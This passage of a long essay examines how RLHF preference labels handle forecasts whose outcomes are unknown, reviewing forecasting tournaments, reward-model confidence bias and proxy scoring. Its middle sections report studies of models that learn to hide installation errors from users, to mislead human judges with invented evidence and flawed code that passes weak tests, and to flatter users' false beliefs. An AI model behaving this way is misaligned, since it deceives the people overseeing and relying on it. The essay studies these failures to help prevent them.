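Length alone correlated with accuracy at 0.12 in the 2019 tournament, which corresponds to 54%. A rater comparing single answers will probably do worse than the table suggests, because the software averaged each forecaster's features over dozens of rationales. Participants also ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's assessment of what they wrote.

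In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) trained models to tell the 500 best forecasters on a public site from the 500 worst, using only a combination of many features of their written justifications. The models were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the groups grew to 1,000 each and included more people of middling skill.

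In a harder test, the models saw only the first justification that each new forecaster wrote. Of the 100 people whom the best model ranked highest, 67 were in the more accurate half. Ranking people by the Brier score of their first forecast, which requires waiting for the outcome, put 62 people from that half in the top 100. One written justification was about as informative as one outcome, mainly because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

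Hedging was a confusing cue to accuracy. Better forecasters used more phrases such as "it seems unlikely", while worse ones used more phrases such as "there will be" and "will continue to". But Zong and colleagues also compared analysts' accurate notes on company earnings with the same analysts' inaccurate ones, and found fewer uncertain statements in the accurate notes. They suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure.

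Preference data often contains two answers from the same model to the same prompt. This is closer to the earnings case than to a comparison of different forecasters, though the analysts' notes were about different companies and the two answers are about the same event. A rater can't infer from either result whether the more hedged or the less hedged answer is the better forecast.

These studies also measured software, and neither had people choose the more accurate of two forecasters by reading their reasoning. Zong and colleagues used outcomes to train their models on which phrases to look for. One of the software's cues linked expressions of doubt with accuracy, so an untrained reader who rates a forecaster lower for expressing doubt would be treating that cue as a sign of inaccuracy.

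### Judging forecasters on their reasoning or on their results

Developers who can't wait for outcomes might ask raters to reward good reasoning instead. Chang and colleagues tried something close to this with people in the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project. They gave 1,850 forecasters the same training in good practice, including the use of comparison classes, and randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy alone, on the quality of their process alone, or on both equally.

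Half of the process score came from ratings by other trained forecasters. About 11 of them read each rationale, without seeing the probability attached to it, and rated how useful it was and how well it applied the training. These ratings are very close to foresight labels. The other half of the score came from behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in previous years, such as updating often and linking to sources.

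The Brier scores below are for each group's averaged forecasts. They run from 0 to 2, so they are twice what the version used for the merger would give.

| Judged on | Brier score | Readings after which the reader changed their own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The people judged on process wrote the most persuasive rationales but made the least accurate forecasts. When rationales led readers to change their own forecasts, 85% of the changes moved them closer to the truth. But changes prompted by rationales from people judged on process improved accuracy no more than other changes did.

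In every group, people who reported following the guidelines more often were also more accurate, but rewarding people for following them produced worse forecasts than rewarding accuracy. In Karvetski and colleagues' figures for the same year, the extra effort went into longer rationales. Trained teams judged on process wrote 73 words per rationale, compared with 54 for ordinary trained teams, and their standardised scores were 0.18 and 0.21 respectively. A feature that goes with accuracy may stop doing so once people reward it, and a language model in training has far more opportunity to exploit this than a volunteer does.

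The gap between individuals was 0.018, much smaller than the gap between group averages, and it appeared only on questions from later in the season. Chang and colleagues tested just one version of process accountability, and better guidelines might have closed the gap. Individuals judged on both process and accuracy did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone, so rewarding reasoning seems to do little harm when outcomes also count.

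### Arguments years ahead of the answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked mostly about events whose outcomes would not be known for decades. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100, first alone and then in teams, where they argued and could revise their estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates hardly converged over months of argument.

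A rater given the best case from each side would have had to choose between superforecasters with excellent records and specialists with relevant expertise. In 2025 the institute scored the short-term questions that had resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists about 9%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The people who did best on the short-term questions held no distinctive view of the long-term risks, so the results don't show whose arguments about 2100 were better.

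Forecasts about AI have kept underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still predicted too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd had published an article arguing that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused Todd of repeating company hype. The article's numbers for the end of 2026 turned out to be too low. The readers' complaint was in effect a foresight label, and following it would have made the forecasts less accurate.

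Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answer in one survey was nearly exact for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A rater who had learned to prefer the more dramatic AI forecast would have wrongly favored that scenario.

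A single mistaken belief about the pace of AI would produce many of these misses, so they are not independent. They still show that a good record on elections and wars did not carry over to a field that was changing unusually fast.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly matches ten professional forecasters against AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question that summer. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

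The result applies to the best bots, but a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The comparison also doesn't rule out a real difference in either direction. The professionals led by 1.25 points in the spring, with a 95% confidence interval from a bot lead of 2.4 points to a professional lead of 4.9, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

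ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute last polled the superforecasters in 2024, so it has to adjust for the different questions used since then, and this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned to poll superforecasters again in the fall.

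*Not So Fast* objected that many of the supposedly difficult questions could be answered from sports or climate records, and that on others the models might be copying the market prices they were shown. Good Judgment, which raised these objections, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scores, found that 442 of its 527 forecasters did worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it.

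The objection that models copy market prices matters less for labelling than for comparing human and machine forecasters. A model that copies a good market price still gives the user a good estimate, quite possibly a better one than the rater's. The objection becomes serious when no market exists, as with most questions people bring to a chatbot.

The strongest systems also do far more work than an ordinary chatbot does for a reply. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes one that read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question. General-purpose models with a news search are weaker. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in a spring 2026 contest, but also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Still, in *The AI Forecasting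 Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### When the rater is the weaker forecaster

Data labelers are not professional forecasters, and they spend minutes on a comparison. On short-term public questions, they may now be less accurate than the model they are rating. If the model gives a surprising probability based on the Ethiopian results, a rater who hasn't read them will probably mark the answer down.

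Even an unbiased rater can prefer the worse answer. Suppose the true chance of the merger closing is 70%, and raters' estimates are normally distributed around that figure. Each rater picks the answer closer to their own estimate. The table gives the chance that a rater picks the worse answer.

| Standard deviation of raters' estimates | Answers of 70% and 90% | Answers of 70% and 74% |
|---|---|---|
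| 5 points | 2% | 34% |
| 15 points | 25% | 45% |

As a model improves, its answers to a given question will tend to lie closer to the truth and to each other, so more comparisons will look like the right-hand column. The labels then become nearly random with respect to accuracy. A weak signal can still survive over thousands of labels, because independent errors cancel out. But biases that raters share, such as a preference for confident wording, remain, and they influence the labels more when raters see little difference in substance.

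### Questions that tournaments leave out

Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average, and organisers had to be able to settle each one from a public record. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare longer test, using 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise may therefore help with some distant questions and not others, and a rater cannot easily tell which kind a given question is.

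Advice about a decision, such as whether to take a job, depends on conditional forecasts of what will follow from each choice. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, people at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

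Conditional forecasts also differ from causal ones. If people who take jobs in other cities later earn more, that may be because ambitious people are more willing to move. To measure how well AI handles this difference, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. This gives a known answer to a causal question, but only about the game.

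## How raters' leanings pass into the learned reward

A reward model learns raters' shared leanings as well as their good judgement. If a modest majority of raters prefer one kind of answer, training a language model on that reward can make it give that kind of answer almost every time.

### What the reward can depend on

Suppose 200 raters compare two answers about a pending merger in March. Their choices depend on the two texts and on what the raters already know or look up. If the deal later collapses, the March labels don't change. The fitted score therefore can't favour the answer that turned out right unless something visible in the text made that answer more likely to be right and raters responded to it. Collecting another 2,000 labels in March would measure the raters' opinion more precisely without adding any information about the outcome.

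Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general version for raters who see only part of what a model did. In their account, a rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to prefer whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then learns the following, up to a constant:

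learned reward = the true value, averaged over what the rater believes may have happened

The raters in the paper don't see some events that have already happened, such as an error during a software installation. The algebra is the same if what they can't see is next June's outcome. The result also extends to DPO.

A missing outcome does no harm by itself on this account. A rater who knows that such deals close 70% of the time will choose the 70% forecast over the 90% one. The trouble starts when the answer changes the rater's belief. Suppose a rater's own estimate is 70%, but on reading each answer the rater moves a fraction w of the way towards its figure, and then works out the Brier score that the answer can expect. For the 70% answer this is 0.21 whatever w is. For the 90% answer it is

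0.25 − 0.16w

Lower scores are better, so the 90% answer looks like the better forecast once w exceeds a quarter. A rater who believes each answer completely expects the 90% forecast to score 0.09. This rater applies a proper scoring rule correctly and has no preference for confident answers, yet still picks the worse forecast. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people without feedback moved 60% of the way towards even an unconfident adviser's estimate. Raters could avoid this error by settling on one estimate of their own before scoring either answer.

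### From a 60% majority to 98% of answers

Suppose two equally accurate answers both put the merger's chances at 70%, but one states the figure flatly and the other opens with "I'm not certain". If raters choose the flat one 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap between the two answers' rewards is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

When RLHF reaches the best trade-off between reward and its penalty on distance from the starting model, the quantity

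r(answer) − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

has to be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one of them, the model could do better by giving that answer more probability. Rearranging gives the exponential formula that DPO starts from, and its constant cancels when we compare two styles:

new odds = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or about 58. A model that started with an even mix of the two styles ends up giving the flat answer 58 times for every hedged one, or 98% of the time. Raising the raters' odds (1.5 to 1) to the tenth power gives the same figure.

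| Raters choosing the confident answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Each cell shows the share of confident answers after training, for a model that started with an even split. The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1.

The penalty fails to prevent this because it is too small. Going from an even mix to only confident answers incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, but raises the average reward by 0.20. Starting from a more cautious model helps only a little. If 10% of its answers were confident at first, the formula still raises that share to 87%.

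Raters' preference for accuracy can offset their preference for confident wording, but only if it is strong. Suppose the confident answer is also the worse forecast, and that raters would choose the better forecast 55% of the time if the wording were the same. This gives the better forecast a reward advantage of 0.20. If the two effects add up, the confident answer's reward is still 0.20 higher, and the trained model gives that answer 89% of the time.

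These figures describe an optimum that real training may not reach, and they depend on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so a β of 0.1 can mean strong pressure in one system and weak pressure in another.

A single figure of 60% also leaves out differences between pairs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when training pressure is weak, the direction of the effect depends on the average log-odds across pairs. Suppose raters choose the confident answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the overconfidence is blatant. Confident answers still win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.02, so the reward very slightly favours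 the hedged style. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers of each style matter more than the averages, so a few very attractive confident answers could shift the result back towards confidence.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, by proving theorems about the chain and testing its later links. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the model agree more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the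 others. The theorems also apply to confidence, which the experiment did not test.

### Confidence, optimism and persuasion

Raters may choose a confident-sounding answer for largely unrelated reasons, and the evidence for each reason is different.

One leaning is to prefer confident wording. The two merger answers above make the same claim, and the rater picks the one that states it more firmly.

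A preference for optimistic content is different from a preference for confident wording. Suppose the charity from the first section gets two fundraising plans, one projecting that donations will double in three years and the other projecting growth of 30%. Even if the plans sound equally confident, a rater who believes both projections will prefer the first because it describes a better future.

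An answer can also argue persuasively for a wrong claim. It might predict that a merger will close, cite three earlier deals that regulators approved, and leave out the two they blocked. The rater then believes something false, even though the answer's tone may be modest.

Removing every hedge and every "definitely" from both texts would address raters' preference for confident wording, but not their preference for optimism or persuasion. Most of the research is about confidence, probably because it is the easiest of the three to vary while holding everything else fixed.

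### Hedged answers in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for confident language in raters' labels. They searched four public preference datasets for hedges such as "I think" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and compared the texts raters chose with those they rejected. They also tested a reward model trained on these datasets, using questions about capital cities and 30 common ways to open an answer.

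| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |

Hedges and emphatic phrases were both less common in chosen texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. So these labels are biased against hedging but don't favor emphatic certainty. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people rate an adviser lower for saying they are "not sure".

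The reward model's penalty for hedging is far larger than the raters' preference. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 9% difference in how often raters choose a text corresponds to well under half a point. The reward model scored plain answers 5.9 points above hedged ones, which implies that raters would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since anyone who knows a capital city has no need to hedge, whereas the datasets cover many kinds of text. But a reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern in its labels when it scores texts that differ only in that pattern.

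Dropping hedges has much the same effect on readers as adding emphasis. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the opening of an AI system's answer to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic ones, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening contained a hedge.

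Confident wording can also make raters miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who rated the answers. They also checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' judgements. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the careful check found fewer.

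A rater who doesn't care about tone can still falsely believe that an assertive answer is more accurate, so telling raters to ignore tone and judge only correctness would not remove this belief. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings, but this doesn't show which caused the other. Factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

### Stated confidence, and two repairs

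Reward models can favor confidence even when it is stated as a number rather than conveyed by tone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and added a line giving the model's confidence as a random number from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer were given a high number (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3), the reward models clearly tended to prefer the copy with the high number. They did so for the better answers, where high confidence makes sense, and also for the worse ones.

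Leng and colleagues also tested language models on a set of common-sense questions before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence was fairly spread out before training and bunched near the top afterwards, with both RLHF and DPO.

They propose two fixes, named after PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One of them, PPO-M, further trains the reward model on four versions of each preference pair's answers: the preferred and rejected answers, each with a high confidence number and with a low one. This training teaches the reward model to score the preferred answer higher when its stated confidence is high, and the rejected answer higher when its stated confidence is low.

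PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence line, scores what remains, and compares this score with a running average of recent ones. An answer above the average earns a bonus for high confidence and a deduction for low confidence, and an answer below the average gets the reverse. The size of the adjustment is

0.5 × |score| × (stated confidence − 0.5)

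with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Take an answer that scores 2.0 and states a confidence of 0.9. If the running average is 1.5, its reward rises to 2.4. If the average is 2.5, its reward falls to 1.6.

Leng and colleagues tested both repairs on two language models and six sets of questions with known answers. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Both repairs consistently produced lower calibration error than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, PPO-M cut one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

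Neither repair needs correct answers for training, so both can be applied to claims that nobody can check yet, but they use approval as a substitute for correctness. PPO-M ties the model's confidence to the answers raters chose, and PPO-C ties it to the answers the reward model scores highly. Approval and correctness mostly coincide on school mathematics, but if raters judging the merger answers favour the one with the more impressive reasoning, either repair will train the model to be confident when its reasoning is impressive.

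PPO-C is also flawed as a way of teaching probabilities, because its adjustment grows linearly with stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of beating the running average, and would fall short by about as much as it would beat it, the model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 10 out of 10. The plain-distance rule for scoring forecasts has the same defect. PPO-C still produced better results than an uncorrected reward, at least over the amount of training that Leng and colleagues gave it.

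### Do newer reward models still lean?

Developers have since worked on these biases, and reward models have improved. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: the one then at the top of a leading benchmark, three others close to it, and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers.

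For each question they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A good reward model should prefer the direct version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. All five reward models significantly favoured the direct version when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

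Fein and colleagues also labelled each answer's confidence as low, medium or high, and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence more when they could identify the right answer. The correlation ranged from 0.35 for the best model to zero for the oldest, so the newer models link confidence to correctness, though weakly.

Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias with a simple correction. They averaged each reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The corrected models penalised hedging less and performed about as well as before on a general benchmark. They still scored direct answers higher on questions they could get right, but scored hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. This depends on the reward model encoding some information about the answer,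 and for next June's merger it encodes at best a rough estimate of the odds.

These tests also use the kind of hedge that people dislike most. A reward model that gives a lower score to "I'm not entirely sure" might treat "a 70% chance" quite differently. Leng and colleagues' confidence scores from 0 to 10 are closer to a forecast, but they were attached to answers that were already right or wrong.

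A biased reward does not always produce a more confident model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with the top-ranked reward model that Fein and colleagues had found to be biased. Ordinary RLHF left the language model's stated confidence and accuracy unchanged. Adding a penalty for long answers shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

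The result of the ordinary run doesn't fit the exponential formula, which predicts that confidence will rise whenever the reward favours it. The starting model had already been through instruction training, which may have removed most of its caution. The reward also favoured other features, such as length, which may have been correlated with lower confidence and offset the bias until the penalty removed them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a developer can't infer a trained model's confidence from the reward model's preferences alone, or assume that removing one bias will leave the others unchanged.

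The models people use still give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and that 40.2% of their unhedged answers were wrong. The study measured what models write, so it can't show how much of this comes from preference labels.

These results also leave open how AI raters behave. Unlike a reward model, which outputs a score, an AI rater reads two answers and gives a verdict, often with reasons. It may know more than a human rater about how often mergers close, but developers usually train such models on human preferences too, so there is no reason to assume they are free of the same leaning.

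### Optimism and the omission of bad news

Lang and colleagues' theory most directly describes the second effect, optimistic content. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the user sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or use a command that hides error messages. A user who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent skipped that step or hid a failure. If the user doesn't suspect hiding strongly enough, a hidden failure gets a better rating than a visible one, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors.

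A plan can do the same by leaving out how it might fail. If the charity's raters don't ask why one plan has no section on risks, it will look better than a rival plan which states that a third of its donors may leave. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the model makes raters overestimate its results by more than the best possible model would, and gets a higher apparent score as a result. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

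They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the model gives up some real performance to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, an agent might try to prove that an installation worked by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. Something similar may have happened in Chang and colleagues' study, where forecasters judged on process alone wrote longer rationales but made less accurate forecasts.

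Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF on partial information produces a model that is not truly optimal, that model must show at least one of these problems compared with a truly optimal model that RLHF would not have chosen. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited and that each course of events always looks the same to the rater. It doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

Most human evidence for the optimism effect comes from studies with other aims. Si and colleagues' reviewers expected AI-generated research ideas to work much better than they did. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings made falsely favorable claims about its products. Neither study separates optimism from the other two effects.

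One possible correction is to model what raters believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where standard RLHF failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The method requires knowing the raters' beliefs, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. Suppose raters think the merger has a 70% chance of closing. To them, a reward of 10 points if it closes and 0 otherwise is worth 7 points on average, the same as a reward of 7 points whatever happens. Labels given in March therefore can't distinguish between the two rewards, although only the first depends on the outcome.

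### Training a model to argue for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the third effect, persuasion, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their main task, a language model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They trained the model with RLHF, using either a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments or a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers from before and after training. They could read the story but had only three minutes for each question.

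In a second task, which involved writing programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
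| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the judges accepted 41% of wrong answers to story questions before training and 65% afterwards. The trained model learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to build arguments that were consistent but untrue. Its programs more often contained errors that the judges' simple tests didn't catch.

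Wen and colleagues presented this as something that emerges from normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted on the forum LessWrong and later presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

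The code suggested why. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the language model received only about the first 482, usually too few to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the argument to be scored. Their scores could therefore reflect how plausible the argument sounded but not whether it was true.

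Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts and had it reason step by step before answering. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore mattered a great deal, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have contributed to the different result.

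They did not repeat the human judging, the version with the task-specific reward, or the full programming experiment. In the programming task, training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they thought such flaws were unlikely to explain most of the effect there.

In a reply included with the critique, the original team defended the setup by arguing that training software commonly cuts long texts. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check a long document either. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that where to draw that line is debatable.

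The critique seriously weakens the study as evidence about ordinary question answering, where a competent developer would give the reward model the relevant text. It weakens the study less as evidence about predictions. When a model forecasts a merger, neither the model, the reward model nor the rater has access to the outcome, and more careful coding can't supply it. The study's flawed setup resembles that situation, and in it the model learned to produce arguments that misled people even though they had the full text.

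The resemblance is only partial, however, because Wen and colleagues' model had to choose one of two answers and defend it, even when it could not determine which was right. A forecaster in that position can say the chances are about even.

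## Labelling while the outcome is unknown

A rater in March can't know whether the merger will close in June, no matter how good the instructions are. The least expensive thing a developer can still do is change the instructions about what raters write down. The developer can also give raters a better estimate than their own to compare the answers with, or give them more time and help.

### Four changes to the rating form

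Raters could write down their own probability before reading either answer, so that neither answer shifts the estimate they judge it by. They also wouldn't have to judge which forecast is better, because software could compare each answer's squared distance from the rater's number. If a rater wrote 72%, the squared distance is 0.0004 for the 70% answer and 0.0324 for the 90% answer.

Averaging raters' written probabilities also picks the worse answer less often than a majority vote does. Suppose raters' estimates are independent and spread around a true probability of 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points. A single rater picks the worse answer 25% of the time, a majority vote of five raters picks it 11% of the time, and the average of their five probabilities picks it 7% of the time.

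When raters estimate a claim's probability before reading the response, that estimate counts against a model that has more information than they do. The form should therefore ask for a second probability after reading, and for the fact or argument that changed the rater's mind. Someone can then check whether that fact is true.

Raters could also score the evidence, the reasoning and the stated probability separately, so that impressive reasoning doesn't distract them from a poor probability estimate. This probably helps less than one would hope, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked factual errors separately from overall quality and still missed more of them in assertive answers. The probability must also count toward the total score, because tournament forecasters judged on process alone made worse forecasts.

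A "cannot tell" option removes some bad labels but also many good ones. Suppose the same raters abstain whenever their estimate is within 10 points of the midpoint between the two answers.

| Answers compared | Worse answer chosen, no abstaining | Worse answer chosen, with abstaining | Labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 70% and 74% | 45% | 42% | 49% |

For close pairs the option is nearly useless, because a rater who is far from both answers feels sure and is often wrong.

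A developer can equalise the wording, for example by having a model rewrite both answers in the same format. There is good evidence that wording sways people and reward models, but it doesn't show that rewriting makes labels more accurate. If one answer gives no number, the developer should ask the original model for one, since a rewriter would have to invent it.

The evidence for all four changes is indirect. A better-tested step is to tell people that someone will score their probabilities. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group learned that the five most accurate people would win $100 and saw an explanation of the scoring. A control group learned that the winners would be drawn at random. The median forecaster in the scored group was about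 a fifth of a standard deviation more accurate and spent about four minutes longer on the survey.

Developers can do the same with AI raters. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks a model for its reasoning, an answer and a probability, and explains the Brier rule with a worked example. But a promise to score people on accuracy only works if someone eventually scores them, and a developer who needs labels this month doesn't have the outcomes to do that.

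### A market price in place of the outcome

One way round this is to score forecasts against a good estimate of the probability instead of the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, call such an estimate a proxy. It could be a prediction market's price or the median of a crowd. The quadratic version of their rule gives a forecast q the penalty

(q − y)²

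where y is the proxy. If a market puts the merger at 75%, the 70% answer gets 0.0025 and the 90% answer gets 0.0225, so the 70% answer wins. It would lose if the price stood above 80%.

The price needn't be exactly right. If it is right on average, so that its errors cancel out over many questions, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + variance of y

where p is the true probability. The variance is the same for every answer, so the expected penalty ranks answers by how close they are to the truth.

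The real outcome is also a proxy in this sense. It is right on average but extremely noisy, because it can only be 0 or 1. On the merger, the outcome favours the better forecast only 30% of the time, whereas a market price with a standard deviation of 5 points around the true probability favours it 98% of the time. This helps explain why, in data from a large geopolitical tournament, Witkowski and colleagues found their rule competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. With thousands of resolved questions, the noise averages out and the outcomes' lack of bias matters more.

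Crowd averages tend to be too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that Witkowski and colleagues recommended an "extremized" average, which moves the crowd's figure away from 50%. This is commonly done by raising the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%. Too large a correction would itself favour overconfident answers. With a power of 2, for example, the average becomes 84%, and the 90% answer would be preferred.

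Under a proxy rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for forecasters who expect the proxy to match their own belief on average. A forecaster who has good private reasons to put the chance of the merger at 90%, but expects the market probability to be 75%, gets the best score by reporting 75%. A language model trained this way learns to predict the market. That may be a large improvement on learning to please raters, but the reward can't train the model to be more accurate than the market. If the market is 15 points too high, the forecast that earns the best reward is also 15 points too high.

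### Predicting another group's forecast

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no prediction market, and some will never have an outcome. Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for these questions. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

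Ideally, the easiest way to predict what careful people will conclude is to work out the answer carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect to reach the same figure if they do it too, the only remaining equilibrium is for all three to say 500 million.

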